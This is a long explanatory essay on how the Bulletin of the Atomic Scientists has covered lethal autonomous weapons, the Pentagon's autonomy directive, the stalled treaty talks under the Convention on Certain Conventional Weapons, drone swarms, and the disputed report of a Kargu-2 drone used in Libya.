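# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

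## The Bulletin and its coverage of military AI

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is an American non-profit organisation that publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about man-made threats to human survival. Its three main subjects are nuclear risk, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies. Its founders in 1945 were Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project. Two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the latest yearly Clock statement, a Science and Security Board sets the hands in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

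The Bulletin publishes most of its writing on military AI under disruptive technologies. For more than a decade it has run articles on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them (campaigners call them killer robots). It has also covered drone swarms and software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Contributors often disagree. Some want a treaty, while others think AI could make weapons more accurate and spare civilians. Signed articles therefore represent only their authors' views, and the Bulletin gives its own view in the Clock statements.

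### Contributors and formats

Staff editors such as Matt Field and Sara Goudarzi write some of the coverage; Goudarzi has written about how cheap drones are changing warfare. Outside experts write much of the rest. Zachary Kallenborn writes on drone swarms. In 2021 he was a policy fellow at the Schar School of Policy and Government and an affiliate of a US consortium that studies terrorism, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on drones and surveillance, has argued in the Bulletin that outdated language hides the risks of autonomous weapons. The physicist Mark Gubrud has criticized US policy on these weapons in the Bulletin since 2013. The Bulletin has also published Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted that policy.

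The Bulletin reserves a section called "Voices of Tomorrow" for "rising experts". Bergstrom's *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty* (2019), published there, argued for American engagement in treaty negotiations. The Bulletin also runs essays, news analysis, interviews and collections by invited experts. In the 2010s it ran written roundtables in which a few authors answered one another over several rounds.

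### The Pentagon's definitions

Many of these articles use definitions from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided that they need no further input to fire. The standard example is a gun that defends a warship. When more missiles arrive than a crew could deal with one by one, the gun selects and shoots at each of them while an operator stands ready to stop it.

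The same policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The usual example is a fire-and-forget homing missile. The operator chooses an enemy ship and launches the missile towards it. Later, without human intervention, the missile's seeker switches on, finds a ship and steers the missile into it. The Pentagon still counts the missile as semi-autonomous on the ground that the operator's procedures make it likely that the chosen ship is the only target in the seeker's view, but Gubrud rejects that reasoning.

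How much review a weapon gets depends on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Under *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the Department of Defense's directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 text also explains that a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. A munition sent to destroy one column could therefore count as semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tank of that model could not.

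The 2023 version of the directive took effect on 25 January of that year and cancelled the 2012 version. The core definitions barely changed, although "human operator" became "operator", which the glossary defines as a person who operates a weapon or platform. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied forces at risk. Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December 2026 no new text is public and the 2023 version remains in force.

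Other countries have not agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Without one, participants in the international debate made wide use of the 2012 American wording, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In the Bulletin, Gubrud (2015) described the confusion over terms as 118 countries met in Geneva for a second round of talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a phrase with no official meaning. The diplomat who coined it had assured Gubrud that "lethal" did not exclude weapons aimed only at vehicles or buildings from the talks.

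Readers of this coverage also need two terms from the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only lawful targets. Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilians excessive harm relative to the military gain.

### From Pentagon policy to the battlefield

Gubrud's first Bulletin article on the directive, *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead*, appeared in September 2013 and has since been reposted by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Payne (2013), in *US moving full speed ahead on killer robots*, drew roboticists' attention to it that same month. A Defense Department spokesman told Gubrud that the directive's ten-year expiry date was routine and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Some people had thought that it imposed a ten-year moratorium, and many had taken it for a cautious document.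 Gubrud read the directive as allowing senior officials to approve a machine that kills people by its own decision, and as allowing the department to waive every requirement except a legal review if there was an urgent military need.

The article also gives some history suggesting that the military was not eager for such weapons. A Navy scientist recalled that in 2003 senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected that robots could not meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality, and doubted they could ever approve one. A poll in May 2013 found that Americans who opposed autonomous weapons outnumbered supporters by two to one, with strong opposition most common among people close to the armed forces. *Listen up, UN: Soldiers aren't fans of killer robots*, a later article in the Bulletin, reports that serving members of the US military were less likely than the general public to support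 using unmanned vehicles in operations, even where these could save soldiers' lives. This supports Gubrud's point only indirectly, because unmanned vehicles are a broader class than autonomous weapons.

In 2015 the Bulletin published a roundtable in which three authors discussed regulation. In 2017 the short film "Slaughterbots" brought the subject to a much larger public. It lasts under eight minutes and opens with a chief executive on stage, demonstrating a tiny drone that recognises faces, dodges and carries an explosive charge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the main person behind the film, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. Crowder (2017) interviewed Russell for the Bulletin that December.

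Russell was motivated by frustration after a very senior Defense Department official told him, in all seriousness, that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the Terminator films. His concern was the number of weapons an attacker could launch, never a takeover. Someone has to fly each remotely piloted drone, so an army can launch only as many as it has pilots for. Software removes that limit, much as it lets Google serve a billion customers without a billion employees, and an attacker who wants to kill more people only has to buy more hardware. In Russell's view, this makes small autonomous drones weapons of mass destruction.

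The drones in the film were computer-generated, but Russell thought building real ones would take good engineering, not a research breakthrough. A self-driving car has to work nearly all the time, while a slaughterbot would be good enough if it worked 90 per cent of the time, or even half the time. He thought a team could build, within a few months, a single quadcopter able to enter a building, find a particular person by face and hand over a rose. He guessed that a miniaturised, mass-produced weapon would take less than two years, given a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project. That is a very large condition, so the second estimate is not a forecast.

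Crowder asked why militaries, which have usually found an answer to new weapons, would not find one to this. Russell said he knew of no effective defence against large swarms, though he admitted that he knew nothing of classified work. The Navy had a laser that could bring down one fixed-wing drone at a time. Crowder also asked whether a treaty would merely leave the weapons to the bad guys. Russell pointed to chemical weapons, which are easy to make from published recipes. He said nobody mass-produces them, because a convention binds governments and chemical companies have to check who is placing large orders. Terrorists who want a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, he said, since autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands.

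That is a good argument about scale, but it leaves out another reason to want autonomy. Gubrud had reported in 2013 that radio links are vulnerable to disruption, and that a weapon that loses contact with its operator must act alone or fail. Even a force with only a dozen drones may want autonomy for that reason.

Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. He could imagine something weaker, either an informal moratorium in which other countries adopted policies like Directive 3000.09 or a partial ban covering only weapons aimed at people. The directive is an odd model for a moratorium, since the Pentagon had told Gubrud four years earlier that it was not one.

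In 2018 the Bulletin broadened its coverage of military AI. With the Stanley Foundation, an American foundation that works on international security, it published a week-long collection on how to manage the spread of military AI research. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opened it with *The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence*. Besides killer robots, militaries wanted AI for logistics, battlefield planning, and quicker and more accurate human decisions. The Bulletin's introduction to the subject added uses ranging from surveillance to nuclear weapons systems. Much of what has worried Bulletin authors since then involves these other uses.

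In 2021 the Bulletin's coverage turned mainly to reports from actual wars. Kallenborn asked whether a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating soldiers in Libya on its own, and in a second article doubted that anyone could verify such an attack. In 2022 Kallenborn discussed a similar report from Ukraine about a Russian loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. The evidence came from a UN report on Libya and from open-source analysts in Ukraine.

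From 2023 the Bulletin's coverage shifts again, to targeting software and the people who are supposed to control it. *AI and the future of warfare* reports that US officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced technologies that they do not trust. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* covers deadly mistakes by automated and semi-autonomous systems that, at least notionally, had a human operator in the loop. Many such systems would not count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definitions.

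### The Doomsday Clock statements

The Science and Security Board has said much less about military AI than the magazine's contributors. Its January 2020 statement warned of AI in weapons that would make decisions to kill without human supervision, and said that militaries were now using AI in command and control. In January 2024, when the board left the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight, it judged that military uses of AI were accelerating. It named lethal autonomous weapons as a particular concern and warned that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could threaten humanity's existence.

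On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever stood to midnight. It wrote that Washington, Moscow and Beijing were all building AI into their armed forces "despite the potential dangers of such moves". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' longer discussion, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board calls logistics and planning uses relatively benign but worries about command and control, especially decisions to use weapons and the control of nuclear forces. It cites the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human will always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might be used in the systems that inform it. But the board warned that even with a human always in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger".

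These passages barely mention killer robots, which were prominent in 2024. "Autonomous systems" appears once, between logistics and cybersecurity in a list of defence applications. Like the magazine, the board has shifted its attention to commanders who rely on a machine's advice. The board sets a single time for nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI together and publishes no separate figure for each, so the four-second change does not measure its concern about military AI. Its recommendation on military AI is milder than its warnings might suggest. It asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss "meaningful guidelines", particularly for nuclear command and control, but does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

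## Ban, regulate or permit: the argument over a treaty

Several of the magazine's contributors have gone further than the board and called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The movement they support is about as old as the Bulletin's coverage. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now Stop Killer Robots. It wanted to ban the development, production and use of the weapons before any army had them. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called for moratoria that spring. By November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states had agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in Geneva. In a 2014 article for the Bulletin, *The Struggle to Ban Killer Robots*, Sandvik, Marsh and Mirshahi remarked on how quickly the campaign had progressed.

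### The case for a ban

In *Stopping killer robots*, Gubrud (2014) argued that autonomous weapons were a great threat to peace because they could be militarily potent. This worried him more than the problem many critics raise, that machines are too crude to tell a soldier from a farmer. He saw Cold War arguments being revived to justify a robotic arms race, and expected the major powers to consider a prohibition only under heavy pressure from civil society. But he thought campaigners could draw on the public's dislike of killer robots and on the traditional law of war, which already had room for demands for human control, responsibility and dignity. In his view, those demands imply strict limits on autonomy.

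Better sensors would weaken an argument based on machines' mistakes, but not this one. The weapons' potency also makes a ban hard to get, because armies want to keep such weapons.

Hansen (2014) argued in *From nuclear bombs to killer robots* that governments had a rare chance to ban a weapon before its first use. The United States first used nuclear bombs, and later armed drones, during crises, when few people were inclined to object and the inventor could shape the law to suit itself, but no such emergency called for killer robots in 2014. That chance has probably gone. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently are already in use in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

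In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that about 1,500 researchers signed in the first days, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky. Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the following year. The signatories expected that armies could field such weapons within "years, not decades", and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that finds and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. They exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans choose all the targets.

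The letter prompted the Bulletin's 2015 and 2016 roundtable, *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*. Heather Roff, the American participant, wanted both a ban and regulation. Her first reason was that the sensors of the day could not identify civilians. They could recognise radar signatures, heat, shapes or a device on a uniform, which helps an army identify its own troops but not tell which of the other people are civilians. She quoted Stuart Russell's remark that "combatant" is "not a visual category". People become lawful targets by taking part in the fighting, which may not show in their appearance.

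Roff also considered peacetime, which the other two largely ignored. The threshold for using lethal force is low in war, but police may kill only to stop an imminent threat to a bystander or an officer, and must otherwise attempt an arrest. An armed drone has no life to defend and cannot arrest anyone. If a suspect poses no imminent threat, the drone can only kill or do nothing, and killing would violate the suspect's rights to life and to a fair trial. Roff also feared an AI arms race and the sensor networks that autonomous weapons would need in cities as well as on battlefields. She thought the surveillance alone justified a ban.

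Roff did not say exactly what she would ban until the last round. Her ban would cover weapons that can learn and change their sub-goals once deployed, much as soldiers work out for themselves how to take a hill. She called a weapon merely automatic if someone has programmed it to scan an area for a certain radar signature or face, because a person has already selected the target. She thought states should regulate these automatic weapons.

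Roff's definition is much narrower than the Pentagon's, under which a munition sent to look for any tank of a given model can count as autonomous. Her ban would not cover that munition. On a plain reading, it would not cover the quadcopter described in the open letter either, since somebody has programmed in the criteria for its targets. This may not have troubled her, because she thought armies were unlikely to use automatic weapons against people.

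### Regulation without a ban

Monika Chansoria, the Indian participant, thought her colleagues paid too little attention to the civilians whom terrorists kill. Chansoria (2015), in *Autonomous weapons and the arduous search for civilian safety*, cited a count of nearly 21,000 Indian civilians and security personnel killed in terrorist violence since 1988. Armed groups survive by hiding among the population, and conventional armies struggle to defeat them. She argued that if a future weapon could pick out the fighters and do little damage around them, governments would have a moral reason to consider it, under rules that limited its lethality. She admitted that no existing weapon could do this.

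The death toll, which includes security forces as well as civilians, measures the harm that terrorists do, but it is not evidence that autonomous weapons would reduce that harm. Roff replied that machines cannot pick out fighters who wear no uniform, and that no state had publicly supported using autonomous weapons against people. Paulo E. Santos, the Brazilian participant, was more hopeful about the technology, because face-recognition software might come to outperform people at matching faces. But he objected that killing suspects without trial would amount to state assassination.

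In her last essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists roundtable, Chansoria took easier cases from Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. An autonomous weapon might attack tanks in a remote desert, warships far from shipping lanes, or enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian flights. With no civilians nearby, it could hardly break the rules of distinction and proportionality. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but it does little to justify using them in counterterrorism, where the difficulty is that civilians are everywhere.

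Santos had signed the 2015 letter because he was a pacifist and would sign any letter against making weapons, but he did not believe a ban would work. Nuclear weapons need expensive laboratories and materials that inspectors can track, but he wrote that any robotics laboratory could within weeks build a machine that follows and fires on anything that moves, even if it could not climb stairs. He thought a ban would push such work underground and be hard to enforce on the battlefield, since a remotely controlled weapon can look the same whether a person or a program is choosing the targets.

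He preferred to have regulators track each development case by case, with strict rules on targets. Responsibility would follow the chain of command, so whoever ordered the use of a weapon would answer for what it did and could not blame a "system error".

Secrecy would seem to threaten regulation as much as a ban, since a government that can hide a forbidden weapon can also hide one that breaks the rules on targets. Roff answered that governments had banned blinding lasers before anyone used them, and had banned chemical weapons with the help of scientists and the chemical industry. To deal with machines that pass as human-controlled, Gubrud and a colleague, Altmann, had suggested that armies supply cryptographic proof that an accountable person was in control. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* mentions the idea.

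More fundamentally, Santos doubted that human control deserved so much faith, given that it had not prevented Hiroshima and Nagasaki. None of these replies addresses this doubt.

### Could AI spare civilians?

In January 2020 Larry Lewis told the Bulletin's readers that supporters of a ban were "in some respects raising a false alarm". Lewis advised the State Department on protecting civilians under President Obama and was part of the US delegation to the Geneva talks. Before that, according to his profile at Just Security, he spent a decade analysing military operations for the Pentagon and co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for senior American commanders.

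His evidence was an analysis of more than 1,000 real incidents in which civilians died. According to Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered*, which quotes the article at length, he found two general kinds of mistake. Military personnel either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants and attacked them. Lewis thought AI could help prevent both. He also described a munition that would search for its intended target and deactivate itself if it could not find it, which might be less dangerous to civilians than conventional air bombardment.

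The incidents are good evidence that people make these mistakes, but not of how often a machine would have made them in the same places. Most of the remedies also don't require an autonomous weapon. Software that warns a pilot about a family in the courtyard leaves the decision with the pilot, and neither Roff nor the signatories of the 2015 letter proposed banning such software. The self-deactivating munition is the only example that counts against a broad ban, because it finds the target by itself and may still be the safer choice.

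Human Rights Watch (2020) rejected the idea that robots would make better soldiers. It reported little interest in discussing the possible benefits of removing human control, and a growing recognition that nobody can program the laws of war, written for humans, into machines. Lewis remembered the talks differently, saying that several nations had mentioned using AI to protect civilians. The United States was one of them, as Bergstrom had reported in 2019. The objection about programming is strong against a machine that has to judge whether an attack is proportionate, but weaker against a munition that only has to recognise a tank and otherwise switch itself off.

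### How a few states can block a treaty

The main diplomatic forum for these arguments has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its rules on particular weapons are in five attached protocols. To add a protocol on autonomous weapons, the members would have to agree twice, first to open negotiations and then to adopt the text. They make both decisions by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. If even one state refuses a proposal, the supporters have to choose between weakening the text and getting nothing.

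The convention's members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. That August, AI researchers and company founders sent the convention a second open letter. They asked governments to prevent an arms race and warned that this Pandora's box, once opened, would be hard to close.

Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, argued that open letters were not enough. She compared them with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which prominent scientists warned of nuclear war. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists and officials could talk in depth, but many people think it did little for nuclear disarmament. Only a few delegations at the Geneva talks included technical experts, and governments could dismiss warnings from afar as advocacy. Vignard wanted scientists to attend the talks, which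 are unusually open to observers, and explain what AI systems cannot yet do reliably.

More expertise might have improved the discussion but could not have removed the veto. By 2019 the CCW had repeatedly renewed the talks without agreeing to negotiate. The United States, Russia, Israel and a few others said it was too early to know whether or how to regulate such weapons.

### Landmines or lasers?

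Stop Killer Robots began looking for a way round the convention. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that the group had modelled itself on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had faced the same obstacle. In the 1990s the CCW's members strengthened their rules on landmines, but campaigners thought the result too weak. They pushed for a separate treaty in talks sponsored by Canada, where no single country could block a full ban. The Mine Ban Treaty ended most large-scale use of landmines outside a few conflict zones and won the campaign a Nobel Peace Prize. In 2008 a similar coalition obtained a treaty against cluster munitions in much the same way. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, but both treaties strongly stigmatised the weapons. Stop Killer Robots therefore had two successful precedents when it said in 2019 that "alternative pathways must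 be pursued" if the CCW produced nothing credible.

Bergstrom accepted this history but advised against repeating it. Armies worldwide had used landmines and cluster munitions for decades, so a treaty could save many lives even without the great powers. Autonomous weapons were new, and she expected only the most advanced militaries to use them for some time. A treaty that left out nearly every country able to deploy them would achieve little, either as arms control or as a moral norm. She doubted that stigma would restrain Russia, especially if it came from a treaty Russia had not helped write.

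Bergstrom preferred the example of the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The United States had long resisted any such rule because it might interfere with other military uses of lasers. During the negotiations, the Defense Department adopted a limited ban of its own. American diplomats then used that policy as the basis for a compromise that was acceptable both to countries that wanted a broader ban and to those that wanted none. Bergstrom thought that Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", could be the basis for a similar compromise if Washington first strengthened it. She conceded that American support would not guarantee Russia's, but thought it would put much more pressure on Moscow.

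The comparison is imperfect because in 1995 the Pentagon had already given up blinding lasers, whereas the directive bans no weapon. Bergstrom herself noted that lasers and autonomous weapons differ in military usefulness. If Gubrud is right about how potent autonomous weapons could be, the Pentagon would find them much harder to give up.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

Support for a treaty has grown considerably since the roundtable. Chansoria noted that only five of the 87 states at the first Geneva meeting in 2014 submitted statements urging a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican. By 2019 about two dozen countries supported a ban. In 2025, 96 states joined UN consultations in New York, and 42 said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate. In October 2026 a group of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous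 Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. They wanted experts to meet for 25 days during 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year's sessions. The group included France and Germany, which in 2019 had wanted only a political declaration.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing, since a state can be willing to negotiate without wanting a complete ban, but the trend is clear. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

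The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to make the decision. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the week. The account comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but it is the most detailed available.

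Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of that plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft spoke of a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. During the night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed from the draft by half past three.

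The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. Its members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, which may have no legal force. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which again draws on the Guardian's reporting. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but allowed that people might see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

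Chansoria was right that a ban was unlikely, but regulation, which she called the only viable path, has made no more progress. Russia refused both "prohibitions" and "restrictions". The roundtable mainly disputed whether to ban or regulate, but in Geneva that question has mattered less than whether the major military powers will accept any binding rule.

Bergstrom's remedy has not been tried, because the United States never dropped its opposition, and the directive she wanted to build on is now being revised. But Russia opposed even the word "negotiate" until the end, which suggests that American support alone would not have been enough this November.

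The other course is to leave, and Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now go elsewhere. They could write a treaty without the objectors, as they did for landmines. Its value would depend largely on whether Bergstrom is right to assume that only the most advanced militaries will have the weapons. Santos thought any robotics laboratory could build a crude one, and Russell thought a capable version needed only good engineering. A treaty with 100 members would bind many likely users if they are right and the weapons spread to dozens of armies, but it would mostly bind countries that were never going to build them if the main users are Russia, the United States and Israel.

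## Drone swarms and the first reported uses of autonomous weapons

In early 2021, the Bulletin had published two articles on drone swarms that considered how far such weapons would spread. Both discuss an October 2016 test over China Lake, California, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office launched 103 small Perdix drones from the air. The drones communicated with one another, flew in formation across a mock battlefield and regrouped. In *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (April 2021), Kallenborn pointed out that engineering students at MIT had created the swarm. If students could do it, he wrote, global proliferation was "virtually inevitable".

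### The comparison with Nagasaki

Kallenborn argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms would be weapons of mass destruction because they could kill on a huge scale and nobody could control them well enough to protect civilians. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he explained that by "fully autonomous" he means weapons that both move and choose targets by themselves.

Kallenborn calculated that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to match the potential harm of the Nagasaki bomb, or fewer if each could hurt several people. The figure counts one victim per drone, which would require every drone to get through, work, and hit somebody no other drone had hit. In a real attack, some drones would fail, defenders would shoot some down, and people would take cover. The largest display Kallenborn could cite was a Chinese record of 3,051 drones in the air at once, about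 a thirteenth of that number, and those drones were following a programmed pattern. He was describing what is possible in the worst case, and he allowed that most swarms would do far less harm than the Nagasaki bomb.

The number of drones needed is no longer much of an obstacle. Kallenborn noted in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War* cites a New York Times figure that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in that war. So drones have already caused mass casualties among soldiers, but over years of fighting and mostly with people directing them. The Nagasaki comparison requires tens of thousands of drones acting together in a single attack, which no country has shown it can do.

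Kallenborn's second reason was that AI could not yet cope with the complexity of a battlefield. Even if each drone had only a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, he wrote, thousands of drones would pose a substantial risk. At that rate, a swarm of 39,000 drones would hit about 39 wrong targets, but it would still be far more discriminating than a nuclear bomb. It would kill tens of thousands of civilians only if somebody sent it against them on purpose or its target recognition failed completely.

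He had a better argument for the second possibility. Because the drones share information, one drone's error can spread to all the others, and inaccurate reports from many drones can combine into a collective mistake. An average error rate would then be a poor guide to the worst case.

He wanted treaties and norms against the spread of swarms. As a modest first step, he suggested adding a category for unmanned systems to the UN register of conventional arms, with a sub-category for drones capable of swarming, so that other countries could see who was acquiring them.

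### What counts as a swarm

Two months earlier, in *Drone swarms*, Verbruggen (2021) had told the Bulletin's readers not to expect a swarm any time soon. Journalists and think-tank writers had been describing swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh, the region that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in autumn 2020. Verbruggen replied that these were simply many drones. In a true swarm, the drones interact and collectively pursue common goals while responding to their surroundings. The drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics each flew a set pattern without interacting with the others. The media also used the term "swarm" for a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, in which people flew several drones by remote control.

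Verbruggen accepted that the Perdix drones had made decisions without human help, but did not think their developers had achieved a fully fledged swarm. Her best evidence was a December 2020 test under a US programme called Golden Horde. The researchers had simplified the mission to two weapons, which chose among behaviours from a programmed playbook, but the weapons bombed the wrong target. One failure is weak evidence of where a technology will be in five years, but it shows how hard it was at the time to make even a very small swarm work.

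She also described more general obstacles. A commander has to keep track of many machines at once, and communicating with them takes a lot of bandwidth. Small, cheap drones have little room for power, computing, sensors and radio equipment. Researchers therefore did most of their work in simulations or laboratories, and flew only a few drones when they went outdoors.

Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as a swarm. Kallenborn defines a swarm as multiple drones collaborating to achieve shared objectives, which the Perdix drones did. Verbruggen's definition also requires the drones to adapt to their environment, so she would call the displays up to then "proto-swarms" at best. Neither thought that an armed swarm had fought a battle, and both wanted governments to start working on arms control before one did.

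Kallenborn and Verbruggen disagreed about how difficult swarming was. Kallenborn conceded that a robust military system would need serious design and testing, but thought that getting drones to collaborate and drop bombs was nothing new. Verbruggen thought developers would struggle to make a useful swarm. Kallenborn also repeated the Indian government's claim that the 75 drones in a military display were a true swarm, but Verbruggen wrote that the drones in a recent Indian demonstration, apparently the same one, had not interacted.

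Verbruggen also makes a less noticed argument about treaties, which is that arms control usually limits individual weapons, but the danger of a swarm comes from how its members behave together. Each drone could comply with a rule while the swarm remained dangerous. Regulators also cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is harder to restrict.

Three months after her article, in May 2021, Israel deployed a drone swarm in what Kallenborn's later book chapter, *Swarming Drones*, describes as the first use in combat. But *A Plague On The Horizon* (2024), from the Indian think tank ORF, explains that the swarm collected and relayed the locations of Hamas militants for follow-up attacks. This was very different from the weapon Kallenborn had described in April.

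### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the same month, Kallenborn discussed a report that a drone might already have attacked people on its own. The 548-page report on Libya's civil war, which a UN panel of experts had published in March 2021, included a short passage on the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In spring 2020, forces loyal to the UN-recognised government had broken out of Tripoli and driven back those of General Khalifa Haftar.

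*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces the passage. It says that unmanned combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", for example the Kargu-2, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops, and it also mentions other loitering munitions. It adds that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

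According to Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, the passage went unnoticed until the Bulletin's article in late May. Kallenborn titled the article *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. In its opening, which Future Timeline reposted, he wrote that the drone "may have" hunted down soldiers. If anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing a person. He admitted that the report was not explicit about deaths but thought it "heavily implies" them, because it linked autonomous weapons to significant casualties of the Pantsir, a crewed air-defence system.

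That inference is weak. The panel wrote that the Pantsir systems "suffered significant casualties", which may refer to vehicles as much as to their crews. It also credited their defeat jointly to autonomous weapons and unmanned combat aircraft, so remotely piloted aircraft could have done all of the damage.

Only some of the news coverage kept Kallenborn's caveats. An NPR story on the site of its member station WRVO had a headline saying that, according to the UN, a drone "With A Mind Of Its Own" had seen combat, but the text explained that the UN report did not explicitly say the drone had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed". Military Africa (2021) stated as fact that the drone had hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers without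 being instructed to.

The report does not even establish that a Kargu-2 attacked on its own. It lists the kinds of weapon with an "or" between them, so it is unclear which kind hit which target. A drone programmed so that it can attack without a data link can still be used with one, and the panel never says whether the link was off. Trimble noted that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency later denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish platforms could have the technology. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it harder to attribute any death to a particular weapon.

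Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the case was new. Armies had been using loitering munitions for years, she told The New York Times for *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), and several manufacturers already said that theirs could act autonomously. The Israeli Harpy, which waits for an enemy radar to switch on and then dives at it, dates from the 1980s. Kallenborn answered that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, but software working from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. This is a real difference in the risk to civilians, although the Harpy is no less autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

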